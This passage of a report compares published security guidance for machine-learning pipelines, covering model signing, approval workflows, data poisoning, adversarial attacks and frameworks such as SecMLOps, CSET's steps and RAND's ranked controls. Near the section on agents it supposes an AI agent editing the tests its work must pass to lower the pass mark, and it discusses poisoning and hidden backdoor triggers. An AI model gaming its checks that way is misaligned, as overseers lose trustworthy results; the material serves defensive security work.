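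In Cisco's comparison of its framework with others, Chang and colleagues rate several on seven subjects, such as supply chains and life-cycle coverage. Only Cisco's own gets a full "Yes" on all seven, which makes the comparison hard to accept uncritically. Their criticism that OWASP's Top 10 lists are deliberately narrow and hard to turn into controls is fairer, but it predates the 2026 edition, which arranges its countermeasures in tiers, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

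They also reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google have published about their own safety and security work. They value the companies' practical experience and red-teaming methods, but note that much of the methodology remains "proprietary or disclosed only at a high level", so outsiders can't easily repeat or verify it. Much of it is also designed for a particular company's products and may not work elsewhere. A small company can therefore learn which threats the leading laboratories worry about, but often not how they test for them.

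### What practitioners recommend

Engineers also learn from blogs, tutorials and cloud companies' documentation, and security is a small part of what they find there. Amou Najafabadi, Haug and colleagues (2026), in *Architecturally Significant MLOps Guidelines for ML Model Integration and Deployment*, reviewed this kind of material. They ran 33 Google searches, took the first two pages of results from each and found 331 different sources. Two researchers assessed each source, and the team kept 103. They then combined similar pieces of advice into 25 guidelines in five categories:

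- CI/CD and automation (6 guidelines)
- Deployment strategies and environments (6)
- Design and integration strategies (4)
- Model serving and inference (5)
- Management of machine-learning components (4)

The most popular guideline, to set up mature CI/CD pipelines, has support from 53 sources. Packaging models in containers is next, with 27. None of the 25 guidelines mentions security by name, but six would help with it:

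| Guideline | Sources out of 103 |
|---|---|
| Return automatically to the old version if a new one performs worse | 9 |
| Try models in a staging environment before live use | 7 |
| Require a person's approval before live use | 6 |
| Separate the training pipeline from the deployment pipeline | 5 |
| Keep models in a registry | 4 |
| Use separate accounts for development, staging and live use | 3 |

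The low numbers don't prove that practitioners neglect security. The team didn't include the word "security" in any of its searches and looked only at integrating and deploying models. It also dropped two categories, data management and process, along with 12 guidelines that had too few sources. The dropped material could easily have included advice on poisoned data or on who approves a release.

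Still, an engineer who searches for general advice on MLOps may well pick up bad habits. One source recommends pickle, a common Python file format, as a lightweight way to package a model. Amou Najafabadi and colleagues repeat this advice and warn about compatibility but not security, even though pickle files can carry hidden code. The sources also tend to recommend specific tools without explaining why, and some cover a practice in a single sentence. The team found far more advice on what to do than on what to avoid.

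### The documents compared

In April 2026, OWASP, NIST, the Cloud Security Alliance and four other organisations formed a group called MOSAIC to coordinate their overlapping work, according to the SANS Institute's *Global AI Security Standard Organizations Gather Under MOSAIC to Reduce Fragmentation* (2026). Until MOSAIC produces results, companies have to choose among the documents themselves, and few will have time for all of them. The email company could reasonably plan its pipeline with the OpenSSF paper and take its test requirements from the AISVS.

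| Document | Publisher | Intended reader | Stages covered | Can its items be tested? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Visualizing Secure MLOps* | OpenSSF | Data, machine-learning, software and security staff | All nine, from planning to monitoring | Some can, such as signatures and scans |
| Top 10 for language-model applications | OWASP | Developers and security teams | Mostly the finished application, with some supply-chain and training risks | No, it lists risks |
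| AI Exchange | OWASP | AI and security practitioners | Development and use | Not written as test requirements |
| AISVS 1.0 | OWASP | Developers, architects, security engineers and auditors | Data collection to retirement | Yes, by design |
| Secure AI Framework | Google | Organisations managing AI risk | Risks from training data to output | No, it sets out an approach |
| *MLOps Overview* | Cloud Security Alliance | Decision-makers, architects and builders | Design to continuous feedback | No, it describes stages and threats |
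| Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework | Cisco | Security staff, developers and policymakers | Data collection to incident response | Attacks can become test cases, but the list of controls is incomplete |
| Review of MLOps guidelines | Amou Najafabadi and colleagues | Researchers and engineers | Integration and deployment | Some can, such as separate accounts |

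## Where do the checklists fall short of process-level guidance?

Most published guidance describes the safeguards a secure pipeline should have, but not who puts them in place, in what order, or what to do when one fails. The gap is easiest to see in the guidance on proving that nobody has tampered with a model, which ETSI, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, NIST and OpenSSF all cover but word very differently.

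### One requirement in four documents

Suppose the email filter's latest model passes its tests on Friday and goes to the mail server on Monday. An intruder who can reach the storage could swap the file over the weekend. To catch this, the company can record the file's hash on Friday and compare it with the hash of the file that arrives on Monday. A digital signature would also reveal the swap, and it shows who vouched for the file, because only the holder of the secret key can produce it.

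Provision 5.2.4-1.2 of ETSI's EN 304 223 requires developers to release hashes for any model components they share. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security has one line on this in Action 7: "Cryptographically sign models, code and artifacts or use hash-based validation as a start".

NIST's AI profile splits the subject between two tasks. PS.1.3, rated high priority, is to protect weights and settings from unauthorised access and changes. PS.2.1, rated medium priority, is to give customers a way to check a release. For AI, this means providing hashes or signatures for the model, its components and its documentation, as well as signatures for later changes to the model.

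OpenSSF advises companies to sign the model at critical points in the pipeline, such as training, deployment and retraining. It also advises them to encrypt the hashes or send them by a different route from the model. The system that receives the model should be able to check the signature.

| Question | ETSI, 5.2.4-1.2 | Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, Action 7 | NIST, PS.1.3 and PS.2.1 | OpenSSF |
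|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | The developer | Not stated | Not stated | The person responsible for security testing signs the pipeline, but nobody is named for the model |
| At what point? | On sharing a component | Not stated | Continuously for stored weights, and on release or change for customers | At training, deployment and retraining |
| By what method? | Hashes | Signatures, or hashes to start with | Hashes, signatures and monitoring, among others | Signatures, and hashes sent separately |
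| What evidence remains? | The published hash | The signature or hash | The hash or signature | Signatures and protected deployment logs |
| What happens on failure? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | The team can return to an earlier signed version |

Six of the 20 cells are empty: three for Canada, two for NIST and one for ETSI. Half of them are in the last row. If Monday's check fails, an engineer could keep last week's model running, fetch Friday's file again, or assume a glitch and carry on. The third choice would defeat the purpose of the check. Only OpenSSF offers any help in avoiding it, but it doesn't specify whether the deployment should stop automatically or who decides what to do next.

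The evidence row is weaker than it looks, because a published hash proves that somebody calculated it but not that anybody compared it with anything. OpenSSF points out that signing works only if someone verifies the signature and confirms that it comes from an appropriate source. An intruder can sign a swapped model with a different key, and a script that checks only whether the file has a signature would accept it. The email company therefore needs a list of the people or systems whose signatures it trusts.

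OpenSSF also covers two cases that the other three entries miss. The first is an old model that has a known weakness but still carries a valid signature. OpenSSF recommends version control to keep such a model from replacing a newer one. This can conflict with the advice to restore an earlier version after an attack, so a company needs a rule on who may order a restore.

The second case is a model that comes inside a larger product. If the product's signature covers the model, a separate check may be unnecessary, but a model that arrives by itself as an update needs its own check. A customer who installs the email filter and then receives a new model every week might need one check for the first delivery and another for each update.

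### Processes without steps, approvals without approvers

Provision 5.2.3-1 requires "secure software supply chain processes" but names none, so it falls short of process-level guidance. ETSI lists four references at the start of the principle: CISA's material on software bills of materials, OWASP's AI Exchange, the 2023 Guidelines and an Australian introduction to AI. An organisation can conform without following any of them, and the introduction to AI is unlikely to describe a supply-chain process.

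Under another provision, companies should assess outside components "in line with their existing software development processes". This suits a bank that has reviewed its suppliers for decades, but if a start-up has only a weak, informal process, its assessments under the provision will be about as weak.

NIST has similar wording. Task PO.3.2 is to "follow recommended security practices" when running development tools, and a recommendation under PO.5.1 is to follow recommended practices for configuring each environment securely. Neither item names the practices, so readers who don't already know them have to find them elsewhere.

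ETSI's companion guide shows that a process description can be short. ETSI (2025) suggests that a company assess each outside component before use, accept only approved sources, record the version, licence and history, and verify the file with a checksum. The fraud-detection company then stores approved models in an internal repository and uses only those in production. An assessor can test this by looking for a live model that isn't in the repository, but the guide doesn't specify who approves a model.

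The same omission is more serious in Action 5, where the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security calls for "approval workflows" for training and fine-tuning but specifies neither an approver nor a criterion. A company could comply by adding a button for the data scientist to press after preparing the data. Even a conscientious approver would struggle to refuse, because without a criterion they would have only their own opinion to set against a colleague's, often close to a deadline.

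Other publishers partly fill this gap. NIST suggests considering human approval for security checks "beyond risk-based thresholds" but does not set the thresholds. OpenSSF recommends reviewing and approving the choice of model early in development, but it also does not say who should approve it.

ETSI's guide has the best version. When the fraud detector uses personal data, the data custodian reviews the plans and signs off the features, the pieces of information the model works from. The developers explain how they will use the data, the risk that the model will memorise it, and the available safeguards. This specifies who does the review, what it covers and some questions to ask, but not which answers should lead to a refusal. The email company could use the same arrangement for its private mail.

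### What the documents leave out

Many safeguards work only if another is already in place, but a bulleted list doesn't show this, however well each item is worded. A company can't restore last month's dataset unless it saved a copy, and it can't compare hashes unless it calculated one earlier. ETSI's EN 304 223 recommends that operators be able to restore a known good state and requires the inventory and version control that make this possible, but it doesn't link the recommendation to those requirements. Action 7 of the Canadian list gives the bill of materials, signing and dependency scanning equal rank.

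OpenSSF does better because it gives the inputs and outputs of most stages, so an engineer can see what must exist before each one begins. For example, data engineers turn raw data into datasets, data scientists turn datasets and existing weights into code and models, and so on until the model is in service. However, OpenSSF doesn't order the measures within a stage. It advises newcomers to start with the most crucial tools that are easy to integrate, but doesn't say which tools those are.

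The checklists also lack failure thresholds. Canada's Action 10 tells organisations to "retrain or retire models that exceed validated bounds" but gives no advice on setting those bounds. NIST recommends verifying the security of development tools at a frequency "commensurate with risk".

A threshold can be hard to set because, as OpenSSF explains, training a model twice on the same data is unlikely to produce the same weights, so a test for tampering often has to accept an approximate match. Suppose two training runs of the email filter without tampering differ by 0.3 percentage points in the share of scams they catch. A limit of 0.1 points would raise a false alarm almost every week, while a limit of five points could miss a serious attack. No publisher could choose the right figure for every product, but it could tell companies to measure the normal variation over several runs, write down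 a limit just outside it and record each time a model exceeds it. The blanks in the Canadian catalogue of controls already work much like this.

The limit must also apply to every new model, because last month's result is weak evidence about a filter that has retrained four times since. A checklist item usually records a system's state at a single point in time, and ETSI said in January 2026 that audits done this way are no longer sufficient for AI systems that keep changing.

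None of the four publishers estimates the cost of any security measure. ETSI requires operators to consider implementation cost when choosing controls, and NIST lists cost among the factors to weigh, noting that companies may need to update their cost models for AI development. OpenSSF warns that security measures can slow development at first and meet resistance from staff. Signing a model takes little work once the pipeline does it automatically, whereas continuously monitoring every development environment may need new staff. Even a rough scale, such as hours, weeks or a new employee, would help a company decide where to start.

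Handovers get more attention, but mainly those between organisations. ETSI expects developers to give operators hashes, test findings and warnings about threats the developers can't resolve. The email company is developer, operator and data custodian at once, so its handovers are mostly between colleagues, as when a data scientist passes a finished model to the engineer who deploys it.

Two of ETSI's provisions do apply inside a company. If the data custodian belongs to the developer's organisation, the developer must include that person in discussions about the system's data needs. Developers should also verify that the system has the security controls the custodian specified. No similar provision covers data scientists and security staff, although they are the people most likely to misunderstand each other. OpenSSF observes that data scientists and machine-learning engineers know much less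 about security, on average, than traditional software developers. Security staff may not realise that a small change in the mix of training data can matter as much as a change in the code.

OpenSSF assigns a security engineer to every stage and has security specialists assist the machine-learning team. This brings the right people together but doesn't specify what they should give each other. For the email filter, a usable rule might require the data scientist to hand over the model file, its hash, a list of the datasets and the test results, and the engineer to refuse an incomplete package.

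The newest omission from the checklists is AI agents. OpenSSF concentrates on classic machine learning and defines roles only for people. ETSI requires developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that it needs to function. ETSI seems to have written this requirement for finished products, but a company could reasonably apply it to a coding agent with access to the pipeline.

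The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security goes furthest toward process-level guidance. In Action 9, it recommends human checkpoints in "automated and multi-agent workflows", decision records that an auditor can follow, and emergency shutdown for high-impact actions. It doesn't say where in a workflow the checkpoints belong.

None of the four publishers addresses whether an agent may sign a model, approve a training run or edit the tests that its own work has to pass. If an agent can edit those tests and is told to get the weekly update through, it could lower the pass mark instead of improving the model, and every later check would then show a pass. A company can reduce the risk by storing the tests where the agent can't change them. It can also give each agent its own account, so the logs distinguish the agent's actions from those of the employee who started it.

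### Plenty of advice, few instructions

The detail is missing even though many guidance documents exist. For *Harmonizing AI Guidance*, Crichton, Reddy and colleagues (2025) at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) collected more than 7,000 recommended practices from 52 reports. They merged new AI guidance with older advice on safety and security into 258 recommendations.

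According to CSET's *Key Takeaways from "Harmonizing AI Guidance"*, the recommendations fall under 34 topics in five categories: safety (ten topics), security (ten), governance (eight), detection and response (four), and privacy (two). Each recommendation has an "AI score" to show how the new guidance fits with what organisations already do. Readers can also see which practices were most prominent across the original documents.

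On average, each merged recommendation replaces about 27 of the originals, which suggests that the 52 reports overlap heavily. But a recommendation that merges "scan every night" with "scan regularly" will probably lose the more useful wording. Prominence is also an uncertain guide to value, because publishers borrow from one another and an item may be common simply because it is easy to copy.

CSET mostly criticises the existing guidance for being hard to use. It describes too much information, scattered across sources and often written in language that many organisations find inaccessible. Practitioners have to sort through it, which takes time, money and expertise that smaller organisations in particular can't spare. No single report covers everything, and CSET estimates that an organisation would need at least seven frameworks to approximate the scope of the merged framework.

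The email company would face this problem even if it were only concerned with tampering. In CSET's scheme, the relevant advice could be listed under supply chain, inventory, traceability, access control or audit logging, which belong to four different categories. The merged framework puts all of these in one place, but it is still a list of 258 things to do. CSET's follow-up, *Operationalizing AI Guidance*, organises the work by when, where, who, how and why.

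In an earlier study, *Designing Secure AI-based Systems*, Schneider, Saha and colleagues (2024) looked for guidance on architecture, meaning how the parts of an AI system should fit together. Six security researchers named 17 organisations that developers commonly consult, and a web search brought the total to 20. Two of the team went through these organisations' publications, picked out 42 promising documents and read them closely. None of the 42 contained architectural guidelines for AI systems, and none came from CISA, OWASP or OpenSSF.

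This result is narrower than it may sound, because the UK-led Guidelines, published in 2023, already had a section on secure design. But general design advice doesn't tell a developer which component should connect to which. Schneider and colleagues also searched academic databases. Of 1,161 articles, only three qualified, all of them reviews of other research. The team drew 16 guidelines from these reviews. One is to add a switch that turns an AI component's decisions into suggestions for a person to review. Some are only loosely related to security, such as the advice to avoid mixing programming languages, and none covers checking that a model is unaltered.

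The same search would find more today. ETSI's guide, with its four worked scenarios, appeared in May 2025. OpenSSF's paper followed in August and comes closest to what the team was looking for, because it includes a diagram of the whole pipeline marked with threats and controls. In October, the Australian Cyber Security Centre published its supply-chain guidance, which covers arrangements from fully outsourced systems to in-house development. But OpenSSF's diagram mainly shows how to produce and serve a model, so it is less useful to a developer who already has one and wants to connect it safely to the rest of a mail system.

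Developers report that they lack clear instructions. In *AI Failures in the Eyes of the Downstream Developer*, Gao, Zahedi and colleagues (2025) studied people who build software on models that others have trained, as the email company does. They interviewed 16 developers, surveyed 86 more practitioners and compared the answers with 874 reports in a public database of AI incidents. The main difficulty they found was too little guidance from policies and regulations, which came up throughout development.

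Most of the developers knew what could go wrong, but their precautions varied widely and were often inadequate at the start of a project, including when they chose a model. Gao and colleagues attribute much of the variation to a lack of concrete guidelines and policies. Poor documentation and gaps in knowledge added to the problem. Weak precautions when choosing a model are a security concern because that is when a hidden backdoor in a downloaded model enters the pipeline.

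Gao and colleagues studied AI failures in general, though, including biased answers and ordinary mistakes as well as deliberate attacks, so their findings are not an assessment of security guidance specifically. People may also blame missing guidelines for omissions that have other causes, such as a lack of time. The study does show that awareness alone doesn't produce consistent practice, which is a problem for any document that mainly lists risks.

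### The case for short lists

One advantage of short lists is that people are more likely to read them. EN 304 223 is 16 pages long, while ETSI's companion guide doesn't reach the tenth of the 72 provisions until page 25. An engineer could read the standard in an afternoon, but would probably keep the guide for reference.

Checklists also suit small companies. CSET notes that much of the guidance on AI assumes a large organisation with plenty of resources. A company with two engineers can't follow a procedure in which one person prepares the data, another approves it and a third signs the model. ETSI allows for this even in its detailed guide, where a small company can train its developers through code review and mentoring, with coding standards that point to public guidelines. The small team behind the open model describes its risk assessment method on a wiki page instead of adopting a formal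 governance framework.

General wording also lasts longer. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security expects its actions to change over the next ten years but its three pillars to stay the same for the foreseeable future. ETSI's provision on hashes doesn't name an algorithm, so it will still make sense when today's algorithms are obsolete. A procedure that names a tool, a version and a menu option may be wrong after the next update. An outdated procedure can do more harm than a vague one, because staff may trust it and follow a step that no longer protects anything.

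A list also leaves room for judgement, and NIST expects organisations to adapt its items and omit those that don't fit. Suppose the email filter's new model fails its signature check during a large scam campaign because a key has expired. A rigid procedure might keep the old model running for days. Someone who understands the purpose of the check could verify the file another way, sign it again and release it within the hour.

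Despite the developers' complaints, Gao and colleagues recommend that policymakers produce more checklists, provided that they keep them up to date and link them to practical guidance on the most effective measures. This division seems right, because the list can stay short and stable while the procedures behind it change as often as the tools do. The recommendation does not establish whether either kind of document reduces attacks.

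The checklists could fill some of the empty cells and still be brief, however. Canada's line on signing is 13 words long. A version that answers all five questions could read: "The release manager signs each model that passes testing, and the deployment system logs every signature check, blocks any model that fails and alerts the security team." This is about twice as long, names no tool and would fit on the same page. A company with two engineers would have to change the job titles, but would know which decisions to make.

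## Which frameworks describe the process itself, and what do they add?

Three frameworks published in 2026 say more than the checklists about how to do the work. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) names the people who approve each model and says what happens when a check fails. CSET puts the steps in order and suggests a team for each, and RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* ranks controls by how much risk they might reduce. *SecMLOps* comes closest to guidance on the process itself, but Zhang, Zhao and colleagues tested the defences inside one model, not whether the process works.

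### Roles and stages in SecMLOps

This report uses "SecMLOps" to mean the framework published in January in the journal *Empirical Software Engineering*. It has four components: people, technology, processes, and governance and compliance. The technology component lists tools for jobs such as encryption and code scanning, much as OpenSSF's paper does. The other three components add more new material.

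Zhang and colleagues define eight roles. A business stakeholder sets the security strategy, and a solution architect designs the system to match it. A data scientist, a data engineer, a software engineer and a DevOps engineer each secure their own part of the work, and an MLOps engineer coordinates them. The SecMLOps engineer tests security, monitors the system and leads the response to incidents.

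The work has four stages:

| Stage | Who leads | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Research and planning | Business stakeholder, with security experts | The team sets goals, finds out which laws apply, lists what needs protection, analyses threats and writes a security policy |
| Design | Solution architect | The architect chooses a model, data sources and technologies that fit the policy |
| Development | Data engineer and data scientist, coordinated by the MLOps engineer | The engineer prepares the data, and the scientist trains and validates the model |
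| Deployment | MLOps engineer and SecMLOps engineer | The team puts the model into service, monitors it, responds to incidents and makes updates |

Zhang and colleagues apply these stages to a system that detects pedestrians for self-driving cars. To analyse threats, they divide the system into 16 parts, such as the outside source of images and the stores of processed data. They rate each part against six kinds of threat, including tampering and denial of service. The SecMLOps engineer judges how likely each threat is, the architect judges its impact on the system, and the MLOps engineer estimates the consequences for operations. Incoming images get a high rating for tampering, as incoming mail would for the email filter.

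The security policy at the end of this analysis is more specific than anything in the government documents:

- **Approval:** Every model needs a signed record of its dataset versions, training settings and infrastructure. The data scientist and the SecMLOps engineer must both approve each new version.
- **Data:** All training data goes through anomaly detection, a comparison with known clean data, and automated screening for signs of an attack. If the data deviates too far, the pipeline quarantines it, and the data engineer and SecMLOps engineer review it.
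- **Robustness:** Before release, a model must keep at least 80% of its baseline performance under two named attacks of a stated strength.
- **Recovery:** If the team detects a possible compromise, it can return at once to the last verified version. It also keeps "safe mode" models ready, which put security ahead of performance.

At least 10% of the training data must be known to be clean. If the email company trains on 40,000 messages, someone has to verify 4,000 of them. At 15 seconds each, that would take about 17 hours, and the company would have to replace some of the verified messages whenever scams changed. This seems manageable for a company whose main product is the filter.

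The policy still has gaps. Zhang and colleagues don't give a figure for how far data may deviate before quarantine, or say what the reviewers should look for before releasing it. They also don't define "performance" in the 80% rule. Some of the labels need correcting too. Listing the system's assets is activity RP4 in one paragraph and RP5 in the next, and the table of roles seems to swap the knowledge that data scientists and data engineers need. These errors are small, but they would carry over into the procedures of any company that copied the labels.

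### What the SecMLOps tests measured

To evaluate the framework, Zhang and colleagues trained the pedestrian detector on 2,975 street photographs from German cities and tested it on another 500. They used three attacks:

- **Data poisoning:** The attacker moves the labelled centre of a pedestrian onto something else, such as a tree or a streetlight. In the main test, each label had a 10% chance of being moved.
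- **Fast gradient sign method (FGSM):** The attacker works out, for each pixel, which direction of change would increase the model's error, then shifts every pixel slightly in that direction. In symbols, the altered image is *x* + ε·sign(*g*), where *x* is the original, *g* is the gradient of the error with respect to the pixels, and ε sets the size of the shift.
- **DeepFool:** The attacker repeatedly estimates the smallest change that would tip the model into a different answer, then goes slightly past that point.

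The defended model combined four techniques. CutMix pastes together patches of different training images so that a single poisoned image has less influence. Early stopping ends training once results on separate validation images stop improving. Adversarial training adds attacked images, correctly labelled, to the training data. Distillation transfers the trained model's knowledge to a smaller model.

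The table gives the miss rate, which is roughly the percentage of pedestrians the detector fails to find, averaged over nine settings that allow different numbers of false alarms. It covers pedestrians who are reasonably large in the image and mostly visible.

| Attack | No defences | Four defences |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.9% | 11.4% |
| Data poisoning | 21.7% | 12.8% |
| FGSM | 35.6% | 14.9% |
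| DeepFool | 38.4% | 18.1% |
| Poisoning and FGSM | 46.2% | 17.6% |
| Poisoning and DeepFool | 52.5% | 18.6% |
| FGSM and DeepFool | 61.4% | 22.8% |

The defences helped a great deal under attack but made the detector slightly worse otherwise. As a rough estimate, if attackers use FGSM on a share *p* of the images, the undefended detector misses 9.9 + 25.7*p* per cent of pedestrians and the defended one misses 11.4 + 3.5*p* per cent. The defended detector therefore misses fewer pedestrians overall only if attackers alter more than about 7% of the images. But this treats every miss alike, and an attacker could choose the moment when a miss would do the most harm, so a carmaker might reasonably want the defences even if attacks were very rare.

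Adversarial training may also raise the miss rate by more than the main table shows. In a separate comparison of training runs, the undefended model settled at a miss rate of 11.3% after 290 passes through the data. The rate settled at 16.35% after 320 passes with moderate adversarial training and early stopping, and at 23.65% after 450 with stronger adversarial training. The moderate setting therefore raised the miss rate by about five percentage points, compared with 1.5 in the main table. The two tests used different settings for early stopping, but Zhang and colleagues don't explain the gap.

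The defended model was also slower, averaging 47 milliseconds per image instead of 39. Security monitoring used another 2.3 gigabytes of memory and 12–15% more processor time. Storing the weights at lower precision cut the slowdown to 8% and kept 94% of the robustness.

All of these results concern the model. A researcher working alone could have added the same four defences without a business stakeholder, a signed training record or a second approver. The tests therefore support adversarial training and similar techniques but provide almost no evidence for the roles, the stages or the policy. Early stopping and adversarial training by themselves sometimes did as well as the full set, so the evidence for using all four defences is also incomplete.

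The poisoning test also differs from the attack that worries the email company. Zhang and colleagues corrupted 5–15% of the labels, which makes a detector worse in general. An ordinary accuracy test would probably reveal that damage, but it would miss a hidden trigger like the ones Souly and colleagues planted.

### CSET's 232 steps

*Operationalizing AI Guidance*, which CSET published in April 2026, helps organisations work through other people's advice. The team broke each of the 258 recommendations in its first report into pairs of an action and a subject, such as "develop strategy", and grouped the resulting 814 pairs into 232 steps. It then attached more than 1,200 papers, reports and web pages that explain how to carry out the steps.

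CSET arranges the steps in the order of an AI project, in five stages with 19 parts that run from self-assessment to improvement. Within each part, the steps go from the whole organisation down to data, models and finished systems. CSET also lists the teams likely to be involved in each step. A data engineer can therefore go straight to the steps on data.

"Secure Software", a step in the "Develop" chapter, is typical. CSET assigns it to the innovation and product teams and links it to three recommendations in the first report. The whole step is three sentences long, in which CSET tells the organisation to follow secure software development practices, reduce the risks from development, outside components and delivery, and apply security best practices to AI models and their code.

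CSET's links are supposed to supply the method. For AI, they lead to the 2023 Guidelines and SP 800-218A, neither of which explains how to do most of what it recommends. An engineer who turned to CSET for help applying those two documents would be sent back to them.

Other steps are more useful. CSET assigns the "Security" step in the "Test" chapter to the cybersecurity team, and its five items include testing against adversarial attacks and red teaming, especially for AI agents. It links to detailed testing guides, including OWASP's. The step has no pass mark, but in the "Define" chapter, at the start of planning, the innovation team sets the criteria a model must meet before release. The "Approve" chapter comes straight after "Test". Setting the criteria before testing matters because a team that chooses them after seeing the results will be tempted to choose ones the model has already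 met.

CSET also marks many of the connections between steps, which bulleted lists usually leave out. For instance, in the step on collecting data, CSET tells the data team to check for poisoning and refers it to a step called "Integrity". That step belongs to the cybersecurity team, so the two teams need to talk, but CSET doesn't say what one should hand to the other. Under "Integrity", CSET says to defend against poisoning and links to an academic article and three OWASP pages. A data engineer who read all four would learn a lot about the attacks but would still have to design the check.

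The guide covers AI agents in more detail than most of the checklists. CSET recommends extending identity management to agents, limiting the actions they can take, and requiring a person to approve actions with serious consequences. The guide mainly discusses agents that an organisation deploys as products, but the same rules would suit a coding agent in the pipeline.

A guide made of links will become outdated quickly. CSET stopped collecting sources in late 2025 and calls the result a snapshot. It also acknowledges that it wrote the steps for any sector and any use, and plans to adapt them to particular uses in a third phase of the research.

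### RAND's ranked controls

*AI Security Guide and Risk Assessment Tool* (Hodgson, Schwindt and colleagues, 2026) is a web guide with a questionnaire for developers, security experts and policy staff. RAND, a US non-profit research organisation, released it in February. The questionnaire recommends controls based on the user's answers, and the guide explains the controls for four phases: design, develop, deploy and operate.

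RAND groups the controls into 15 families and deliberately repeats 11 of them, including access control, supply-chain security and logging, in all four phases, because the same safeguard takes a different form in each. For the email filter, access control limits who can change the training data during development and who can query the model in operation. A company using a checklist with a single line on access control could think it had finished after restricting access to the training data.

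Within each phase, the controls appear in order of how much risk they might reduce. RAND took lists of threats from OWASP and the Berryville Institute of Machine Learning, a research group, and gave each control a weighted sum of the threats it addresses. Suppose poisoning has a weight of 3, model theft 2 and prompt injection 4. A control that helps against poisoning and theft would score 5 and rank above one that helps only against prompt injection, which would score 4. (These weights are invented, because RAND's explanation of the ranking doesn't include the real ones.)

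This is a sensible way to produce a first draft, but the exact order is unreliable for several reasons. A sum like this raises a control's score for every threat it addresses, even if it barely helps. In RAND's section on training, the top control is to anonymise data and collect less of it, partly because this is supposed to reduce data poisoning. Anonymising the email filter's training data would protect people's privacy, but the 250 forged messages would remain, with the names removed. Monitoring the training for anomalies, which is at least aimed at poisoning, comes fifth.

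Threats also overlap, both between the two sources and within each one. RAND's tables include both "Training Data Poisoning" and "Data Poisoning Attack", which come from separate OWASP lists. If both count towards the sum, a control against poisoning scores twice for the same threat.

A reader can't reproduce the order from the tables either. For evaluating a model, RAND ranks simulated attacks first and lists two threats they address, prompt injection and input manipulation. Penetration testing and fuzzing (feeding a program malformed input) rank second, with the same two threats plus security misconfiguration. If all the weights are positive, the sum for all three threats must be larger than the sum for two of them, so penetration testing and fuzzing should rank above simulated attacks. The tables probably show only some of the threats RAND counted.

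The threat labels also need care because OWASP's codes can change between editions. RAND labels training data poisoning LLM03, a code from an older edition of OWASP's list. In the 2025 edition, which CSET links to, poisoning is LLM04 and LLM03 is supply-chain risk.

A ranking built on lists of known threats also can't account for a control's ability to stop unlisted ones. RAND's own researchers have since examined generative AI systems component by component instead. In *A Structured Approach to Identifying and Characterizing AI Vulnerabilities*, Alhajjar, Romanosky and colleagues (2026) found 31 classes of vulnerability, most of them fundamentally different from ordinary software flaws. A ranking based on those classes might look quite different.

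RAND describes the order as a starting point and notes that an organisation's risks depend on its own threats and existing controls. The email company could use the ranking to decide what to discuss first, then move items up or down. It should not drop a control just because it ranks low.

### A healthcare pipeline checked against NIST's framework

The three frameworks describe what an organisation should do. *Feasibility of MLOps-based healthcare pipelines in ensuring the Cybersecurity Framework* (Robustelli, Marfoglia and colleagues, November 2025) instead assesses which security requirements are already met by a pipeline at DARE, an Italian foundation for digital health.

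The pipeline collects medical images and other patient data, cleans it and converts it to standard clinical formats. It then stores the data, trains models on it and shows doctors the results. The researchers pair these steps with common tools, including DVC and MLflow, which OpenSSF also suggests, and Prometheus and Grafana, which display a model's performance.

The paper compares the pipeline with three categories of requirements from version 2.0 of NIST's Cybersecurity Framework. A requirement counts as "direct" if MLOps and good security practice meet it with no further work, and as "indirect" if the pipeline needs other tools or additional development to meet it.

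| Category | Direct | Indirect | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data security | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Continuous monitoring | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Carrying out a recovery plan | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 4 | 5 | 6 |

The perfect score for data security mostly reflects an assumption. Robustelli and colleagues assume from the start that the pipeline already has encryption, access controls and secure communication, and three of the four requirements are to protect data in storage, in transit and in use. DVC and MLflow would record which version of a patient dataset was used to train a model, but someone would still have to encrypt the dataset.

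The six requirements the pipeline doesn't meet are more informative. Three cover monitoring of the physical environment, staff activity and outside providers' services. The three on recovery cover deciding how to operate after an incident, checking that restored systems work, and declaring the incident over. Most of the six depend on people's decisions or on events outside the pipeline. If the email company goes back to an earlier model after a poisoning attack, its tools can supply the old version, but a person has to decide when the filter is safe to retrain.

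Any company could make a similar table for its own pipeline in a few days, and the "not met" column would show where it needs written procedures. The exercise doesn't show that DARE's pipeline is secure, because the researchers described it only in outline and didn't attack it.

### One task in all four

The differences are clearest on a single task, so the table below uses the five questions to compare what each publication says about bad training data.

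| Question | Zhang and colleagues | CSET | RAND | Robustelli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | The pipeline screens the data, and the data engineer and SecMLOps engineer review problems | The cybersecurity team | Not stated | Not stated |
| At what point? | Before training | From sourcing to disposal | During training | Before training |
| By what method? | Anomaly detection, comparison with clean data, and automated screening | Integrity checks, with links on poisoning | Watching the training for anomalies | Data-checking tools such as Great Expectations |
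| What evidence remains? | A signed record of dataset versions | Not stated | Not stated | Tracked versions of the data |
| What happens on failure? | Quarantine, then manual review | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

Only SecMLOps covers all five questions, and it is more specific than the others on most of them. RAND's method is probably the weakest against a small attack because it relies on watching the training loss, a measure of how wrong the model's guesses are, and 250 forged emails among 40,000 would hardly change the average. Comparing new data with a clean set might work better, but only if the forgeries differ from real mail in some way that the software measures.

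A full set of answers still doesn't prove that a procedure works. Proving that would take a trial in working organisations. For example, testers could secretly plant forged data in several companies' pipelines and count how many companies notice. Zhang and colleagues instead used a public dataset and a single graphics processor, and Robustelli and colleagues studied a real organisation without testing its defences. CSET and RAND drew on existing publications and expert advice.

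The frameworks are also weak on cost. Zhang and colleagues measured the extra memory and processing time but not the hours that eight roles and two approvals would take. CSET tells the finance team to fund the system for its whole life but doesn't estimate how much money that would take. RAND ranks controls by the risk they might reduce, so a cheap control and an expensive one with the same score rank equally. A company with a limited budget would want to divide the benefit by the cost before choosing.

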